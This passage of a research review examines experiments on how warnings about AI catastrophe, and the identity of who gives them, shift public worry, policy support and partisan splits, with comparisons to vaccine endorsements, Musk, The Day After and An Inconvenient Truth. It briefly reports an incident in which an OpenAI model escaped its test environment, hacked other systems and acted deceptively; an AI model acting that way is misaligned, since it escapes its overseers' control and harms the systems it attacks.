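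*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes the same distinction. It accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and judged the distraction complaint largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. However, that attention might have grown faster without the competition. The effect on institutions will probably stay uncertain, because nobody can randomly assign some legislatures to hear about extinction and others not to.

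### From worry to support for rules

The most informative experiment on policy support comes from a master's dissertation. With funding from Lightspeed Grants, Johanna, a student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article said that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by escaping control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

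The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave the highest score, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest score was a third of the control group's. Readers also found this article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

The fear article also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to want the pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to.

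The result for regulation was different. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The hope article produced the highest average support. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more believable. Readers who felt afraid were also more likely to support the agency, so the hope article's higher average can't be explained by fear failing to raise support.

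A plausible reason for the difference is that a pause makes sense only to people who think the danger is severe, while an agency can appeal to people who are mildly worried. If so, the right tone depends on the policy. Fear would help MIRI, which wants a worldwide shutdown, more than it would help a group that wants a licensing office.

The explanations are less certain than the main results. Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read, but not their feelings or their faith in regulation. Someone who already trusted the government might both expect an agency to work and want one, whatever the article said. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory noted that, with only one article for each tone, some other feature of the text could have caused the differences. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

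A larger experiment from May 2024 supports the finding on regulation, though the article it used wasn't mainly about catastrophe. One group read a mock news story of about 400 words on AI's dangers to jobs, health care, public safety and schools, while a control group read only a definition of AI. The story raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. A matching story about AI's benefits made people more optimistic but didn't reduce their support for regulation.

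A flaw in that experiment probably made the stories look more effective than they were. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a story, but the control group had no story to read, so the people who remained in the other groups may have been more attentive. The story about dangers also lowered trust in science by 0.22 points. Catastrophe messages often rely on the authority of scientists, so it would be a problem if they lowered that trust too.

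A one-sentence warning had less effect in an experiment published in 2021. Some Americans read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", close to what Hawking said in 2014. About 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message.

Warnings may also weaken confidence in safety testing. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm. Mandatory testing is one of the main goals of AI oversight advocates, so a warning that makes testing look futile could reduce support for their proposals.

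The finding about testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, and the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of the reading. Another 718 people read neutral passages and answered both sets. Subtracting their change would have corrected for this, but the researchers didn't do so when they tested the Doomsday packet. The result on society is more certain because the researchers asked the same single question both times. The answers were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the main concern of most catastrophe messages.

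In the main part of the experiment, those 718 people read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some texts made the software sound human, with phrases about how it thinks and makes decisions, and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. The texts were neutral explainers, so this doesn't directly test warnings like Musk's demon, but it suggests that what a text says matters more than how human it makes the machine sound.

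### Choosing the best and worst message

Much of the evidence that extinction is a poor theme comes from tests that ask people to compare messages. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigns to begin with everyday harms, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

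Their method was *best-worst choice*, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling. Each respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and least compelling. After 15 screens, each person has seen every message three or four times. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as most compelling and how often as least compelling. If the two are equal, it scores about zero.

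Making people choose shows small preferences more clearly than asking for ratings, because people often rate everything highly. Jobs came first, and children's safety was also near the top. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of the public, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Ranking messages against each other doesn't show whether any of them persuades people. In an invented example, 10% of people would write to a legislator without any prompting, 16% would after a message about jobs, and 13% would after one about extinction. Most respondents would prefer the jobs message, and the extinction message could come last even though it works. If the extinction message instead cut the share to 7%, it could come last with the same score. A best-worst test always ranks one message first and another last, even if all 18 are useless. Detecting persuasion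 or backlash requires a group that saw no message.

The method also relies on people's guesses about what would move them to act, and the researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt those guesses. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

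Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can also lower a theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. The other two messages on that theme averaged about zero.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted weapon could also kill a great many people, so the existential messages may have done worse less because the danger was too big than because readers couldn't picture it. The researchers suspect that global tensions at the time helped the weapons messages.

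A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, reached a similar result. The preregistered, randomized trial was run in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on an online forum, participants read about various harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The essay links this to the size of the movement, since the biggest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to London that February.

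Two tests in different countries are decent evidence that a campaign with room for only one message shouldn't choose extinction if it wants people to act. The tests don't show whether someone who signs a petition because of jobs would also support rules on superintelligence, which is what a campaign most needs to know.

### When somebody answers back

Most of these experiments showed people a warning and no reply. AI Impacts accidentally included replies in its first round, listing counterarguments under each argument. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger, seven raised it, and 12 didn't change it. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

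The sample was only 40 people, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds of its survey instead of assigning the counterarguments at random. The result is still the best evidence in this literature that a warning can leave people less worried than before when they also hear the counterarguments. Famous warnings tend to draw replies, and President Trump's "hoax" post came within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

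At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts report proposed testing this by following each counterargument with a response.

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the main round, below the one about music. Participants read that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. Their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the 5% figure was probably reassuring to most of them. The same reader suggested that people had moved their answers toward the experts' number. If that is right, Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20% would raise the estimate of someone who starts at 2% and lower the estimate of someone who starts at 40%.

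Each argument had about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily be wrong. Appeals to expert agreement can also work in positive messages about AI. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* describes two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientists' agreement increased support for research on socially beneficial AI, though only indirectly, by changing what people thought scientists believed.

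In the AI Impacts survey, the arguments that raised risk estimates most were about human failings, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and change that comes too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species or an agent with its own goals raised them less. Musk's warning about a demon and Hinton's about a superintelligence that "could easily get rid of us" are both of this weaker kind.

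### Different questions, different answers

| Study | People | Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | Before and after | Estimated chance of extinction | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Random groups, with a control | Ratings of catastrophe and present harms | Catastrophe up slightly, no consistent change for present harms |
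| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Random groups, with a control | Perceived risk, support for a pause and for regulation | Fear did most for risk and a pause; all articles raised support for regulation |
| Mock news stories, May 2024 | About 3,000 Americans | Random groups, with a control | Importance of federal regulation | Up 0.21 on a 7-point scale |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Before and after, with a control argument | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 1.3 points alone, down with counterarguments |
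| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Choice among 18 messages | Which message would most prompt action | Extinction last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 Britons | Random groups | Willingness to act | Extinction lowest, 14 out of 100 |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 attendees at a talk | Before and after | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | Before and after | AI's effect on society, confidence in testing | Both fell |

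Most of the apparent conflicts between studies arise because researchers asked different questions. Johanna's readers became more supportive of a federal agency after reading about catastrophe, while Trippenbach's respondents ranked existential risk last. The same person can hold both views. One Toronto art student, for example, wanted regulation but already feared for her career.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a national survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. A warning may therefore convince more people that extinction is likely without making AI a higher priority for them, and the experiments that asked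 only for a probability can't show whether this happens.

Data collection for every study in the table also ended before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so none of them measured how people respond to warnings heard alongside that event. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes dial tests, in which an audience turns a dial to show its reaction as it listens. The firm hadn't planned to use a real case of harm but found it needed one to make catastrophic risks plausible. Participants who heard about the Hugging Face attack still brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script included an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

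## Whether the speaker's identity splits an audience by party

In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played groups of conservatives and liberals a script that argued for rules on AI. It urged them to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

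If people simply believed the famous names on their own side, the result should have been the opposite. Musk gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns in 2024, and Republicans like him far more than Democrats do, so his name should have helped most with conservatives. The other two names may have cancelled that effect, or conservatives may have doubted the danger whoever described it. The script named all three men together, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

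In dial tests, software averages the audience's dial ratings second by second so researchers can see which sentence loses people, and a moderator then asks the group why. The method is useful for finding weak lines but poor at measuring persuasion, because participants aren't randomly assigned to different scripts. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its summary gives no group sizes or scores and doesn't name a client. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so the party difference may come from a few dozen participants.

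In a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The new story may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious had also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had tested poorly, with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, and had added a line admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Even without those changes, the comparison would be between a warning and an event. It suggests that evidence persuades conservatives better than the word of AI executives, but it doesn't show which speaker they would trust.

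Failing to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe may also matter less than it seems. In the July round, participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. After the August script, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular rules to the general idea of "more regulation".

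### The same words from different speakers

In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) asked people for their opinions on immigration reform and housing foreclosures during the 2008 presidential campaign. Everyone read the same description of the policy, but some also read that Barack Obama supported it, or that John McCain did. Both candidates really held these positions.

In a summary for the American Journal of Political Science (2014), Nicholson reports that neither candidate's name raised support in his own party, but each made supporters of the other party more likely to oppose the policy. A campaign that wants votes from both parties would therefore lose support by using a polarizing figure.

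For *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (2023), Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst recruited more than 13,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2020 election. They used recordings of real speeches on immigration by Obama and Donald Trump. Each president had called for both tougher enforcement and protection for some immigrants, so the researchers could take an excerpt supporting each position from each man's speech. An actor then recorded the same words.

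Some participants heard a president, some heard the actor and some heard nothing. Others heard a president pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, to test whether the voice alone changed people's views by reminding them of their party, and it did not.

The presidents' speeches moved beliefs in both parties by roughly 2% to 8% toward the speech's position. In nearly all cases, most of that shift also occurred when the actor read the words. The president's identity mattered only when he contradicted his party's usual line in front of his own supporters, as when Trump praised immigrants to Republicans. His identity then accounted for 44% to 60% of the change. Together, these speeches narrowed the gap between the parties by 30%, and about half of that came from the speaker's identity.

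Participants knew the actor was reading a presidential speech and could guess whose, so he wasn't a neutral messenger. Even so, hearing the other party's president made no clear difference, while in 2008 the other party's candidate drove people away. This is probably because Nicholson's respondents had little to go on besides the name, while these participants heard an argument several paragraphs long. If so, a headline such as "Musk warns of AI doom" should split people by party more than an interview in which he explains himself.

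Afrouzi and colleagues explain their result with two quantities. One is how surprising it is that this person gave the message. The other is how much more the listener believes the message when it comes from this person than when it comes from anyone else. Multiplying them gives the change in belief when the listener learns who is speaking:

*change = (1 − chance the listener gave to this speaker) × (belief if it is this speaker − belief if it is someone else)*

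Suppose a Republican hears an anonymous speech about AI catastrophe and thinks there is a 5% chance that the speaker is Trump. He would put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if the speaker were Trump and at 30% otherwise, so he puts it at 31.5%. Learning that the speaker is Trump raises his estimate to 60%, an increase of 28.5 points, or 95% of the 30-point gap.

Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is Bernie Sanders, and would put the risk at 25% if it were and 35% if it weren't. His estimate starts at 30%, and learning that the speaker is Sanders lowers it by only 5 points (0.5 × 10). When listeners already expect a warning from someone, learning that he gave it changes their estimates little, whether he is an opponent or an ally.

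These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the most valuable messenger for a divided audience is a trusted leader who has never given the warning before. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that a trusted leader can also widen the gap between the parties by saying something surprising. Trump's "hoax" post in September 2026 was probably less surprising, because his administration already opposed AI regulation.

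### Vaccine endorsements

The Covid vaccines are a useful comparison because Trump, Joe Biden and Obama all recommended them. Baxter-King and colleagues ran ten experiments with 85,191 respondents, two of which tested endorsements. In October 2020 they asked 14,946 Americans how likely they would be to get a free, safe vaccine. Some read an extra phrase saying who endorsed it.

About two-thirds of people who saw no endorser said they were likely to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by about 9 points on average, as Democrats became less willing to get the vaccine and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

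When the question named both men, Trump's negative effect and the party split disappeared, but Fauci's positive effect apparently did too. Campaigners who collect signatures from both scientists and polarizing figures may therefore avoid a negative effect and a party split, but their list could still persuade fewer people than the scientists alone. The experiment didn't pair two polarizing figures from opposite parties, which is the mixture the Future of Life Institute has sought.

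Endorsements did worse in spring 2021, when Baxter-King and colleagues tested eight of them on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Biden's endorsement lowered people's intention to get the vaccine by about 10 points and Obama's by about 11, and unvaccinated Democrats reacted badly too. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. Trump had begun attacking him after losing the election, but the sample had also changed, since people who wanted a vaccine could often get one by then. Of the 15 endorsements in the two experiments, only Fauci's in October 2020 worked as intended with all audiences.

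Trump's vaccine endorsement did better when researchers tested it only on his own voters. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, some of whom watched short videos. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely, in relative terms, than the control group to say they would get it rather than that they wouldn't. Another trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially effective with conservatives. The researchers thought opinions had hardened by April 2021.

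| Experiment | Speaker | Compared with | Speaker's own party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson, 2008 | Obama or McCain | No name | No change | More opposed |
| Afrouzi and colleagues, 2020 | Obama or Trump | An actor reading the same words | More persuaded, but only when the leader broke with the party line | No clear difference |
| Baxter-King and colleagues, October 2020 | Trump | No name | Strong Republicans more willing | Democrats less willing |
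| Baxter-King and colleagues, spring 2021 | Biden or Obama | No name | Less willing | Less willing |
| Robertson and colleagues, 2021 | Trump | Control group | More willing | Not tested |

Unlike these experiments, which all measured what people said, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) counted vaccinations in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on YouTube ads showing a 27-second clip of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They randomly chose which counties with lagging vaccination rates would see the ads.

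The average county that got the ads recorded an estimated 103 more vaccinations than it otherwise would have, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. At roughly a dollar per vaccination, that would be very cheap. But the margin of error runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more, so the true effect could be zero.

The effect was also larger in counties where Trump's support was below the median of 69%. If trust in the speaker were all that mattered, his strongholds should have responded most. Perhaps the people there who were still unvaccinated in late 2021 were the hardest to persuade. The trial compared the ad with no ad, so a doctor might have been as persuasive as Trump.

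Giving facts sometimes worked better than citing names. In 2022, Baxter-King and colleagues told vaccinated adults that doctors expected another winter surge and that boosters were among the best protection. Their intention to get a booster rose by about 8 points, equally in both parties. That fits Engagious's experience when it replaced three names with an incident. But details of how contagious the Delta variant was had no effect on people who were still unvaccinated in September 2021.

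### Entertainers, scientists and journalists

The eight endorsers in the spring 2021 experiment included the basketball star LeBron James and Jorge Ramos, a news anchor on the Spanish-language network Univision. Neither of their endorsements helped, and the effects of all eight ranged from unclear to clearly harmful.

This is thin evidence about celebrities because it covers two men, one sentence and an audience that had already passed up a vaccine. Neither man was politically neutral, since James had campaigned for Hillary Clinton and Ramos had clashed with Trump at a press conference. Matt Damon has publicly supported Democrats, so some Republicans may hear his warning about AI as partisan.

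Survey experiments also don't measure an entertainer's main advantage, which is reach, because they show participants the message directly. A celebrity who is slightly less persuasive than a scientist could still persuade more people by reaching a larger audience.

Ordinary professions seem to matter much less than famous names. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts that described AI as either good or bad for the environment and came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

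The content had large effects. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when they came from a scientist and by 30 when they came from the news. They also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. The messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. With that many outcomes tested, chance alone will often produce one such difference.

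The results from Brodeur and colleagues don't show that the speaker is irrelevant in warnings about AI. Unlike "a scientist" or "a journalist," the names "Musk" and "Sanders" lead readers to associate a claim with a party. The study's two sources were also nearly the same, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. The claims it tested were about energy use, which sound much less extraordinary than claims about human extinction, and readers have less reason to ask who is speaking when a claim is easy to believe.

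Even scientists can divide an audience by party. In 2021, 79% of Democrats but 45% of Republicans were confident in science as an institution. In an experiment with about 1,630 Americans, researchers told people what share of scientists, of their own party or of the other party supported more nuclear power, and asked them to estimate that share before and after. Learning the figure for scientists raised people's estimates of scientists' support, but by less among conservatives.

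Seeing the figure for their own party's support lowered Republicans' estimates by about 7 points in the researchers' comparison, an effect the researchers liken to backlash. A simpler explanation is that people had overestimated their own side's support and corrected themselves. Every group in the experiment saw a message, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and no message named a famous person. Still, the result suggests that telling Republicans what other Republicans think about AI won't automatically persuade them.

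### Musk as a test case

Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and has since gone from a fairly neutral celebrity to one of the most divisive people in America. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls from before and after the change. In August 2021, 21% of Democrats viewed him positively and 28% negatively, compared with 30% and 17% of Republicans. About half of each party had neither view. By March 2025, 92% of Democrats viewed him negatively and 75% of Republicans viewed him positively.

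The Dispatch's *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025) collects polls that show when the parties' views of Musk diverged. The table gives his net rating, the percentage with a favorable view minus the percentage with an unfavorable one.

| Poll | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | +52 | +12 | −6 | 58 |
| January 2023 | +46 | +5 | −45 | 91 |
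| November 2024 | +68 | 0 | −60 | 128 |
| February 2025 | +59 | −18 | −69 | 128 |

Most of the change in Democrats' opinion of Musk came before he campaigned for Trump. It followed his purchase of Twitter in 2022, when he laid off much of the staff and loosened the rules on extreme content. His statements about AI didn't cause the change, but it affected who would listen to him on AI. A campaign that recruits a popular, neutral celebrity can't be sure the celebrity will stay neutral until a bill comes to a vote.

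Republican support for Musk hasn't been stable either. After his public quarrel with Trump in June 2025, his net favorability among Republicans fell from +59 to +39 in about a week, according to The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*. Around the same time, fewer than 10% of Democrats viewed him favorably, according to YouGov's *What Republicans think of Musk and Trump*. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 38% of Americans viewed him favorably and 58% unfavorably, slightly worse than a year earlier.

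Musk also has a conflict of interest. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and was still building AI when he gave his July 2026 warning. As with Altman, listeners can treat this as a reason to trust or distrust the warning, and those who distrust Musk can conclude that he started late and wants his rivals to slow down. Unlike Coxon, he gave up nothing to deliver his warning.

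Tesla's sales are the best evidence that people act on their feelings about Musk. Gillingham and other Yale economists collected monthly new-vehicle registrations for every county from March 2020 to April 2025. They compared Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter. Problems such as Tesla's aging models should have hurt sales everywhere, so a drop concentrated in Democratic counties points to politics.

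The comparison was flawed because Tesla sales had been rising faster in Democratic counties before the purchase. To account for this, the economists measured how sharply that trend reversed after October 2022 and, separately, compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties. Both methods gave similar answers. The economists estimate that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States by April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did.

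Industry analysts were skeptical of the estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). It implies that Tesla would have sold about a million vehicles a year in the United States without Musk's political activity, but its best year there was 2023, when it sold about 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many. The evidence that Musk's politics reduced sales is more convincing than the estimate of how much.

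Lost Tesla sales don't show that people stopped believing what Musk says. A Democrat could refuse to buy the car because it would give him money and display his brand, yet still think he is right about the danger of AI. The liberals in Engagious's July groups, who found the script with his name in it fairly convincing, may have made a similar distinction.

Buyers who rejected Tesla because of Musk mostly chose other electric or hybrid vehicles. Sales of those vehicles rose by 17% to 22%, replacing almost all of the lost Tesla sales. If people treat AI the same way, Democrats who can't stand Musk could still support safety testing, provided that somebody else is also arguing for it.

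Musk's unpopularity still hurt the shift to electric cars, though. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that without the Musk effect, California would have been on track to meet its 2026 target for zero-emission vehicles, presumably because some buyers settled for ordinary hybrids, which don't count. They also cite a survey in which Musk's public persona reduced Democrats' support for Tesla without increasing Republicans'. Nicholson had found the same pattern with Obama and McCain.

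## Two earlier mass warnings: The Day After and An Inconvenient Truth

Elon Musk became divisive years after he first warned about AI, but Al Gore was already polarizing when he starred in *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change, because he had been a Democratic vice president and had lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush. *The Day After*, ABC's 1983 television film about nuclear war, centered on fictional families in Kansas and Missouri rather than a polarizing public figure.

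If a speaker's party splits an audience, ABC's *The Day After* should have alarmed Republicans and Democrats alike, and Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* should have divided them. Comparing the films can't settle this, because they also differed in subject, style and audience. But researchers surveyed viewers of both, and Americans have argued about climate change for twenty years since Gore's film, far longer than any survey experiment lasts.

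### A nuclear war without a narrator

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, a record for a television film. *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how the film's makers tried to keep it neutral. They turned down the Defense Department's help when officials insisted the script blame the Soviet Union, and they cut a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States planned to station in West Germany. No character states a political position. ABC also wanted to avoid controversy because it feared conservatives would pressure its advertisers.

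Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, wanted to reach viewers who had no interest in nuclear war. He said he was after "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on". *The Flying Nun* was a gentle comedy then in reruns.

The film became political anyway. Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", because Reagan's officials had suggested that people could easily survive a nuclear war. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the buildup of nuclear weapons, got early copies and sent out kits for viewing parties. The television preacher Jerry Falwell called the film "a pre-emptive strike" against nuclear deterrence and demanded equal airtime.

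The publicity hardly moved opinion on policy. A George Washington University poll found no change in support for the freeze movement after the broadcast, and *Time* reported another poll in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose. One reason may be that up to 80% of Americans had already supported a freeze in 1982, which left few people to win over. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one, and the film did not address that doubt. Voters who want to slow AI down but expect China to race ahead have a similar worry.

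Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, looked beyond policy and found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds. People thought they were less likely to survive one, were less keen to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. But they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

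That last result fits poorly with Kim Witte's theory, which predicts that frightened people who feel powerless will try to control their fear instead of the danger. The theory might still be right about behavior, because Schofield and Pavelchak measured only what people intended to do. Overpeck found no mass mobilization, though more than 500 people attended a vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, the city destroyed in the film.

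Many of the changes appeared both in people who had watched the film and in people who hadn't. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity around it was partly responsible. If so, a famous warning can affect far more people than those who hear it, and a survey experiment that shows it to only some respondents will miss this wider effect. The 1983 result is also less certain, because without a group the publicity never reached, nobody can separate the film's effect from that of other news in a tense autumn, when the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner.

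### What the White House did with the warning

Before *The Day After* aired, David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, complained that the film didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war. He had a political motive, but his complaint was accurate.

The Reagan administration used the film's warning about nuclear weapons to argue for keeping them. Immediately after the broadcast, ABC interviewed George Shultz, the secretary of state, who said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that American policy had rested on this idea for decades. Two days later, Reagan called the film "well-handled" and said his policies were meant to prevent such a war. This may help explain the poll in *Time*, although nobody tested whether the interviews changed people's minds.

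Reagan's private reaction was stronger. He wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed", and according to Overpeck it showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. But he responded by speeding up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and kept deploying the Pershings. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediate visible effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

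In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, including the Pershings. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, so it is hard to give the film much credit. Trippenbach and colleagues say it succeeded in affecting policy, but the study they cite as evidence, by Schofield and Pavelchak, surveyed households, not officials.

Reagan's response suggests that frightening a president about AI may not lead to oversight. A president who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone might instead decide that the United States must build the most powerful system first, or build AI defenses against the threat. People who issue warnings need to specify a remedy, because otherwise leaders will choose one themselves.

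### Gore's lecture

*An Inconvenient Truth* opened across the United States on 2 June 2006. It earned about $22 million at the box office by the end of September, or three or four million viewers at that year's ticket prices. Most of the film is Gore lecturing on the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. The only specific advice appeared during the credits and covered personal habits such as changing a light bulb or checking the tires.

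Gore's viewers had chosen to see a film about climate change, and most of them were probably worried already. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), by the psychologist Jessica Nolan, reports one study of moviegoers and another of students. The film raised people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to cut emissions. A month later, the students' willingness hadn't necessarily turned into action.

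In a British study described by The Conversation, people who saw clips from *An Inconvenient Truth* felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived. *The Day After* left viewers feeling helpless, perhaps because individuals can take small steps on climate change, such as changing a light bulb, but can do little about nuclear missiles. The sense of empowerment may not last. Howell found that British viewers of another climate film became more concerned and felt more able to act, but both effects had faded within 10 to 14 weeks.

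The best evidence on behavior comes from *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011). Jacobsen studied carbon offsets, which are payments people make toward projects such as wind farms or tree planting to make up for their own emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit seller, gave him records of 12,902 purchases, and the film's distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played.

Because people near those theaters bought more offsets anyway, Jacobsen compared the change in purchases in June and July 2006 in zip codes within 10 miles of a showing with the change in more distant ones. The economists who studied Tesla's sales used the same method, called *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that purchases in both groups would have followed the same trend without the film, and they did follow similar trends before the film opened and after it left theaters.

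Offset purchases near the theaters rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere, but the effect had almost disappeared by October. The offsets typically covered one year, and there was no second rise in June and July 2007, which suggests that the people the film persuaded didn't renew. Carbonfund sent them no reminder, so some may have forgotten.

The absolute numbers were tiny. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in the nearby zip codes in those two months, and Jacobsen attributes 182 of them to the film. Even if every other seller had seen the same boost, the total would have covered one year's emissions from about 5,500 American households.

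The film played more often in liberal areas, but its estimated effect on offset purchases was larger in conservative ones, though that difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that Gore repelled Republicans, but the data identify buyers only by zip code, and those in conservative areas may have been local Democrats.

### Whether Gore divided the parties

In 1999, 76% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told Gallup they were concerned about global warming. By 2007, according to the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, the figures were 85% and 46%, and the gap had grown from 17 points to 39. In a March 2026 Pew survey, reported by PureSource News, the gap was wider still, at 54 points, on a somewhat different question. In that survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said that human activity causes climate change.

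The Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) blames Gore for part of the partisan divide on climate. The institute, which often criticizes mainstream environmentalists, points out that the parties moved further apart on several Gallup and Pew questions in the two years after the film. It was responding to Joe Romm, a climate writer who denied that Gore had played any part.

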